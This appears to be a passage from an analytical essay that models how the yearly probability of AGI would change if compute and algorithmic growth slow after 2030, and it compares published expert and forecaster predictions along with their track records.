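Someone with no idea how much effective compute AGI requires might give every order of magnitude the same chance of containing the threshold. Suppose compute and algorithms each improve 3x a year through 2030, so effective compute grows 9x a year, or 0.95 orders of magnitude, and the annual chance of AGI is 10%. Each order of magnitude then has a 10.5% chance of containing the threshold. The table shows how the annual chance of AGI changes if growth changes at the end of 2030.

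| After 2030 | Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly chance | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0.95 | 10% | 65% |
| Compute 1.5x, algorithms 3x | 0.65 | 7.0% | 51% |
| Compute 1.5x, algorithms 1.5x | 0.35 | 3.8% | 32% |
| Compute stops, algorithms 3x | 0.48 | 5.1% | 41% |
| Both stop | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Both taper from 3x to 1.5x | 0.83, falling to 0.35 | 8.8%, falling to 3.8% | 41% |

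In the last row, compute and algorithms each improve 2.6x in the first year, then 2.3x, 2x, 1.8x and 1.6x, and 1.5x from the sixth year on.

Slower but steady exponential growth stops the annual probability of AGI from falling further, but doesn't return it to its earlier level. If compute and algorithms both grow 1.5x a year, the annual probability stays at 3.8%, and the cumulative probability takes 27 years to reach 65%, which the old trend would have reached in ten. Over the first decade, a taper recovers a little over a quarter of the probability that a sudden slowdown would remove.

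How fast algorithms improve matters more than the shape of the slowdown. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving 3x a year, the yearly chance of AGI would be higher than if progress in both slowed. Algorithmic progress may also slow later than compute growth. With the lag in the earlier example, the yearly chance is 6.0%, 4.9% and 4.4% in the first three years, then approaches 3.8%.

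### Case 2: a threshold probably above the 2030 level

If AI in 2030 is still clearly short of AGI but on a path that leads there, the next few orders of magnitude are more likely to be enough than the last few were. Suppose the threshold follows a normal distribution centred three orders of magnitude above the 2030 level, with a standard deviation of two. The table gives the conditional chance for each year.

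| Year | No slowdown | Compute 1.5x, algorithms 3x | Both 1.5x | Both taper to 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 2031 | 9.3% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 2032 | 16% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 11% |
| 2033 | 25% | 13% | 4.6% | 13% |
| 2034 | 35% | 17% | 5.7% | 15% |
| 2035 | 45% | 22% | 6.9% | 14% |
| 2040 | 79% | 48% | 15% | 22% |
| Total, 2031–2040 | over 99% | 96% | 57% | 81% |

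With slower steady compute growth, the annual probability of AGI never drops if algorithmic progress keeps its pace. If algorithmic progress immediately slows in proportion to compute growth, the probability falls from 4.4% to 2.8%, then passes its old level in 2033. A taper in compute growth prevents this temporary drop. But every slower path makes AGI less likely in each of these years than it would be with no slowdown, so the slowdown delays AGI even where the annual probability doesn't drop.

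The two kinds of probability are also easy to confuse in this case. With fast algorithms, the unconditional probability peaks at about 14% in 2035 and falls to 4% in 2040, while the conditional probability keeps rising to 48%.

Davidson found a similar rise in models where AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. The yearly chance starts very low, because the breakthroughs can't plausibly all happen in one year, then climbs for decades and slowly declines. The table doesn't show the decline because it uses a normal distribution, which makes the threshold almost certain to lie within a few orders of magnitude of the centre. If AGI might need vastly more compute, the yearly chance should eventually level off or fall.

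### Case 3: a threshold probably below the 2030 level

Many people who expect AGI this decade think the present trend in compute growth will be enough to reach it. If developers reach the level of compute this trend projects for 2030 without building AGI, these people should doubt their model as well as raise their estimate of how much compute AGI needs.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives equal weight to two views. In the first, AGI arrives once effective compute reaches some uncertain threshold. The threshold is normally distributed in orders of magnitude, with a mean two orders of magnitude below the 2030 level and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Compute reaches that mean in late 2028 if the present trend continues. In the second view, AGI needs something that more compute doesn't supply, and has a 2% chance of arriving each year regardless of compute growth.

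| Year | Yearly chance, no slowdown | Yearly chance, both 1.5x after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 9% |
| 2028 | 21% | 21% |
| 2029 | 24% | 24% |
| 2030 | 14% | 14% |
| 2031 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| 2032 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 2033 | 2.0% | 2.3% |

By the end of 2030, four years without AGI have reduced the weight on the compute view from 50% to 2.5%. The yearly chance of AGI therefore falls sharply even if compute keeps tripling, and slower growth can't prevent the drop. From 2032 on, the chance is slightly higher with slower growth, because the compute view takes longer to rule out.

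Davidson does the same kind of update with real history. He starts in 1956 with equal weight on first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020, the most optimistic of these has only 7% of the weight. The update lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

The drop is this steep only because the compute view makes such a confident prediction about the 2020s. "This decade or bust" could therefore be right about the drop for a reason that has little to do with chips or power. Someone with a wider range of possible thresholds for AGI would learn less from a few years without it.

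### If AGI depends on more than compute

AGI may need new ideas more than it needs compute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection to Cotra's forecast because he expected a new approach to make its calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such shift had happened by early 2026 and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. 80,000 Hours says that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade.

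If half of the 10% yearly chance in Case 1 came from ideas that arrive at a constant pace, a proportional slowdown in effective compute would reduce the total to 7% rather than 3.8%. The total would also be 7% if algorithms kept improving 3x a year, since either way half of the progress continues as before.

New ideas depend on researchers, however, and the research workforce can't keep growing at its present rate either. If it stopped growing, Davidson's trials based on researcher-years imply that the yearly chance of AGI from new ideas would fall gradually, by about half over a decade. If the total number of researcher-years had been growing 11% a year, it would grow 9.9% in the first year after the workforce stopped growing, 9.0% in the second and 5.2% in the tenth.

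Another objection is that a lab with more compute can run more experiments, even if its compute is growing slowly. If each unit of compute spent on experiments had the same chance of producing AGI, the yearly chance would rise with the amount of compute instead of falling. At 1.5x growth, it would go from 10% in 2030 to almost 15% in 2031.

But this assumption oddly implies that, if compute had been tripling every year, the chance in 2025 would have been only about 1 in 2,300. Davidson counts percentage increases instead because ideas get harder to find and the amount of effort AGI needs is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Experiments may also have to grow along with the largest models, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two models, in which case a larger stock of compute doesn't allow more of the experiments that matter. A larger stock probably raises the yearly chance somewhat, but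 it is unlikely to raise it in direct proportion.

Elapsed time could matter more than either compute or ideas. 80,000 Hours says AI may be able to learn some important work only from years of real-world data, which would require companies to deploy it widely first. It also considers the view that innovation comes from learning by doing across the whole economy. It thinks most of these obstacles can probably be overcome but could delay AGI into the late 2030s.

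If the chance of AGI depends only on calendar time, slower compute growth doesn't affect it. On Davidson's central assumptions, the yearly chance falls only from 1 in 374 after 2030 to 1 in 384 after 2040. If AI has to build up experience in real workplaces, the chance could rise in the 2030s as more companies use it. That rise would be smaller if compute growth had slowed because customers weren't willing to pay for AI, since companies would then adopt it more slowly too.

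### When a taper removes the drop

In the compute model, the yearly chance of AGI doesn't fall if the chance per order of magnitude rises by at least the same factor as growth falls. If growth drops suddenly from 0.95 to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, the chance per order of magnitude has to become 2.7 times as high within a year to offset the drop. In Case 2 it becomes only 1.7 times as high, so the yearly chance dips. If growth tapers over six years instead, the chance per order of magnitude has to rise by only 15–25% a year.

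A taper therefore removes the drop in annual AGI probability if compute is growing fast enough toward a level likely to produce AGI. If each order of magnitude of compute is equally likely to produce AGI, a taper makes the drop smaller but doesn't remove it, because nothing offsets the slower growth. A taper makes no difference if the probability falls because people have lost confidence in compute, or if the probability never depended on compute.

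Cotra's estimates give a rough idea of which case applies. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that the largest systems of 2028 could train models with about 5×10²⁸ FLOP. If algorithms improve 3x a year throughout the 2020s, that is equivalent to about 3×10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's median for short horizons is 2.5 orders of magnitude below this level, which would be Case 3. The median for long horizons is 4.5 orders of magnitude above it, which would be Case 2.

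The truth may lie between them. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI has already passed the point where a horizon of seconds would have been enough, and that horizons of years are probably unnecessary because people can divide most projects into shorter tasks. The midpoint of Cotra's medians is about one order of magnitude above the 2030 level. The table centres a normal distribution on that midpoint and compares two spreads, assuming algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

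| Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | Slowdown to 1.5x | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Taper | 15% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | At once | 15% | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | Taper | 11% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | At once | 11% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With the narrower spread, a taper keeps the yearly chance of AGI close to its 2030 level, while a sudden slowdown halves it. With the wider spread, the chance falls by about a third by 2036 even under a taper. The wider spread seems closer to the real uncertainty, since the anchors range from about 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution. If so, the yearly chance needn't drop sharply in 2031, as the objectors argue, but it would still be lower by the mid-2030s, as the proponents argue.

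## What expert forecasts imply about the years after 2030

Published forecasts are another way to check whether the yearly chance of AGI will fall after 2030. They can show what informed people believe, which may be wrong. Forecasters usually publish only a few dates or percentages, so one has to calculate the yearly chances from those.

### The 80,000 Hours scenarios

In October 2026, 80,000 Hours put very roughly 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. It put 30% on a medium scenario before 2036 and 30% on everything else, including AI that remains a tool for decades. These figures assume no major pause in AI development.

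The fast scenario has no exact end date, but the medium scenario begins with transformative AI not having arrived by the end of 2029. If the fast scenario ends then, its 40% is spread over three and a quarter years, or about 12 percentage points a year. The medium scenario's 30% is spread over six years, or 5 points a year. The unconditional annual probability therefore falls by more than half.

The conditional probability, which leaves out the cases where AGI has already arrived, falls much less. If the chance is the same in every year of a period, then:

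yearly chance = 1 − (S₂ / S₁)^(1/t)

S₁ and S₂ are the probabilities that AGI has not arrived by the start and end of the period, and t is the period's length in years. The probability of no AGI falls from 1 to 0.6 by the end of 2029, which gives a yearly chance of AGI arriving of about 15%. It falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over the next six years, which gives a yearly chance of 11%.

That is a drop of about a quarter, but whether the yearly chance falls or rises depends on when the fast scenario is assumed to end. The yearly chance is the same in both periods if the scenario ends around September 2030, and it rises from 11% to 13% if the scenario runs to the end of that year. A later end is quite possible, because 80,000 Hours cites the AI Futures Project's views as an example of the fast scenario, and under those views AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks could arrive as late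 as 2033.

The percentages are also imprecise. 80,000 Hours says they can easily move by 25 points depending on the day. If ten points move from fast to medium and the original end date is kept, the drop becomes a rise from 10% to 13%.

These scenarios also can't independently support the scaling-window argument, because the medium one already assumes that progress slows after 2029. They are more useful for showing the size of the drop implied by a leading proponent's own numbers. That drop, from 15% to 11%, hardly matches the substantial decrease that 80,000 Hours predicts for research-capable AI.

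### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project explicitly models a slowdown in compute growth. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is short of AGI but close to the research-capable AI that the scaling-window argument depends on. The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

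Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, uses the model to estimate a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thinks these figures are too confident and lowers them to 60% and 80%. In the model's forecast, the chance that an Automated Coder arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, falls from 29% between mid-2026 and January 2030 to just under 20% over the next five years. In Halstead's own forecast, it falls from 23% to 13%.

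Slower compute growth causes some of this fall. In a reply to a reader under an AI Futures Project post, someone who appears to be one of the model's developers wrote that the later part of the forecast is spread over more years partly because "compute and human labor growth is slower the further we project out".

The yearly chance of an Automated Coder arriving would probably fall somewhat even with steady compute growth. The model runs many simulations with different assumptions. By 2030, most of those in which an Automated Coder is easy to build have already produced one, so the remaining simulations are mostly those in which it is hard to build. Halstead's adjustment makes the fall steeper for reasons that have little to do with compute, such as unknown obstacles and the possibility that developers can't make AI trustworthy as fast as they make it skilled. He thinks the model's spending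 data are out of date and expects more capital spending than they imply. Isolating the effect of compute would require running the model twice with otherwise identical assumptions, once with a slowdown and once without.

A simpler calculation shows why a slowdown affects mainly the later years of these forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months. He estimates that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028, when compute growth would hardly have slowed.

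Kokotajlo is somewhat encouraged that extrapolating revenue and time horizons gives him similar dates. The three methods are not fully independent, though, because he chose the main assumptions in each.

### Forecasts based on overall judgement

The other forecasters gave a date or a probability without publishing a model to support it. Where their curves fall, the cause could be slower compute growth, a shortage of ideas, expected regulation or growing doubt about present methods.

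In February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. If "by 2029" means the middle of that year, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 8% until then and about 10% over the next four years. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which requires general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers this definition too strict in one way, because robotics lags behind, and too lenient in another, because it doesn't require AI to complete long projects or produce new scientific insights.

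By July 2026, the median forecast for this question was October 2032, and the median for a separate Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" was August 2028. A median alone can't show whether the yearly chance rises or falls after the median date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they agree by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065.

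Multiplying these by 80% gives overall probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, although combining medians from two questions is only approximate. The yearly chance of AGI is then 1.7% until 2039, 2.6% from then until 2050, and 2.7% from then until 2065. Without the multiplication, the rise would look steeper, from 2.2% to 3.6% and then 4.5%, because assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 pushes up the yearly chance as fewer years remain.

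AI researchers answered a similar question in a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans. The median answer was a 25% chance by about 2032 and 50% by 2047, which implies a yearly chance of 3.3% until 2032 and 2.7% after that. If the 25% date were 2034, the yearly chance would rise slightly instead of falling.

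The table compares the first two periods that each forecast allows. The AI Futures Project's row uses Halstead's own figures.

| Forecast | Periods compared | Unconditional, points a year | Conditional yearly chance | Treatment of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, if "fast" ends with 2029 | 2026–2029 and 2030–2035 | 12, then 5 | 15%, then 11% | Judgement that assumes a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | 2026–2029 and 2030–2034 | 17, then 4 | 23%, then 13% | Explicit model, adjusted by judgement |
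| Metaculus, general AI | 2026–2029 and 2029–2033 | 7, then 6 | 8%, then 10% | Overall judgement |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2023–2032 and 2032–2047 | 2.9, then 1.7 | 3.3%, then 2.7% | Overall judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026–2039 and 2039–2050 | 1.5, then 1.8 | 1.7%, then 2.6% | Overall judgement |

The yearly chance falls most clearly in the forecasts that expect powerful AI soonest. This fits the scaling-window argument, but the chance would also fall if these forecasters lost confidence in compute after 2030 passed without AGI.

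The expert panel's numbers don't show what happens around 2030, because their first period runs to 2039. The yearly chance could rise until 2030 and fall afterwards without changing that period's average. Older forecasts, from a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, do divide the years at 2030. Experts there gave AGI a 3% chance by 2030 and 45.5% by 2050, which means an average yearly chance of 0.4% until 2030 and 2.8% afterwards. For superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, the yearly chance rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. But both groups made these forecasts before ChatGPT, when AGI by 2030 seemed remote to nearly all of them.

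Many experts may not expect a compute boom before 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the power capacity of the world's largest data centres. The median expert expected 92 GW by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024, or growth of only 17% a year. Several compute projections put AI data centres alone at around 300 GW by then. A forecaster who expects slow growth throughout has no reason to predict a sudden change at the end of the decade.

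### The record of these forecasters

In the same late-2025 survey, experts predicted AI's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

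According to a reader's comment under the article, GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 hard problems, while earlier models had together solved three. A difference of two problems is weak evidence for a leap of five years.

However, other tests also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks, superforecasters more so than domain experts. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. AI could already manage tasks of about three hours in September 2026, and if that length doubles every four months, it will reach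 eight hours in early 2027.

This bias affects whether the yearly chance of AGI rises or falls, as well as when AGI is expected. Suppose the expert panel is right about a 40% chance by 2050, but the chance reaches 20% before 2033 instead of 2039. The yearly chance would then fall from 3.1% before 2033 to 1.7% afterward, instead of rising. It might still rise if the experts have also underestimated progress in the 2040s.

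The researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording. They gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task by about 2032 but, according to 80,000 Hours, only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These estimates can't both be right, since the job consists of tasks. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079.

People who expect AGI soon have forecast benchmarks more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were too low on cybersecurity tasks (forecast 62%, actual 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%). Their largest miss was on revenue. They expected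 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion.

Within this group, those who expected the milestone by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the sceptic Ege Erdil. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore weak support for any particular forecast of the 2030s.

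Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters and finds that most of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

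Some of the forecast revisions are large compared with the effect in dispute. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030 in about three months, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. Lifland's previous forecast placed most of the probability after compute growth begins to slow, while the new one places half of it before the middle of 2030.
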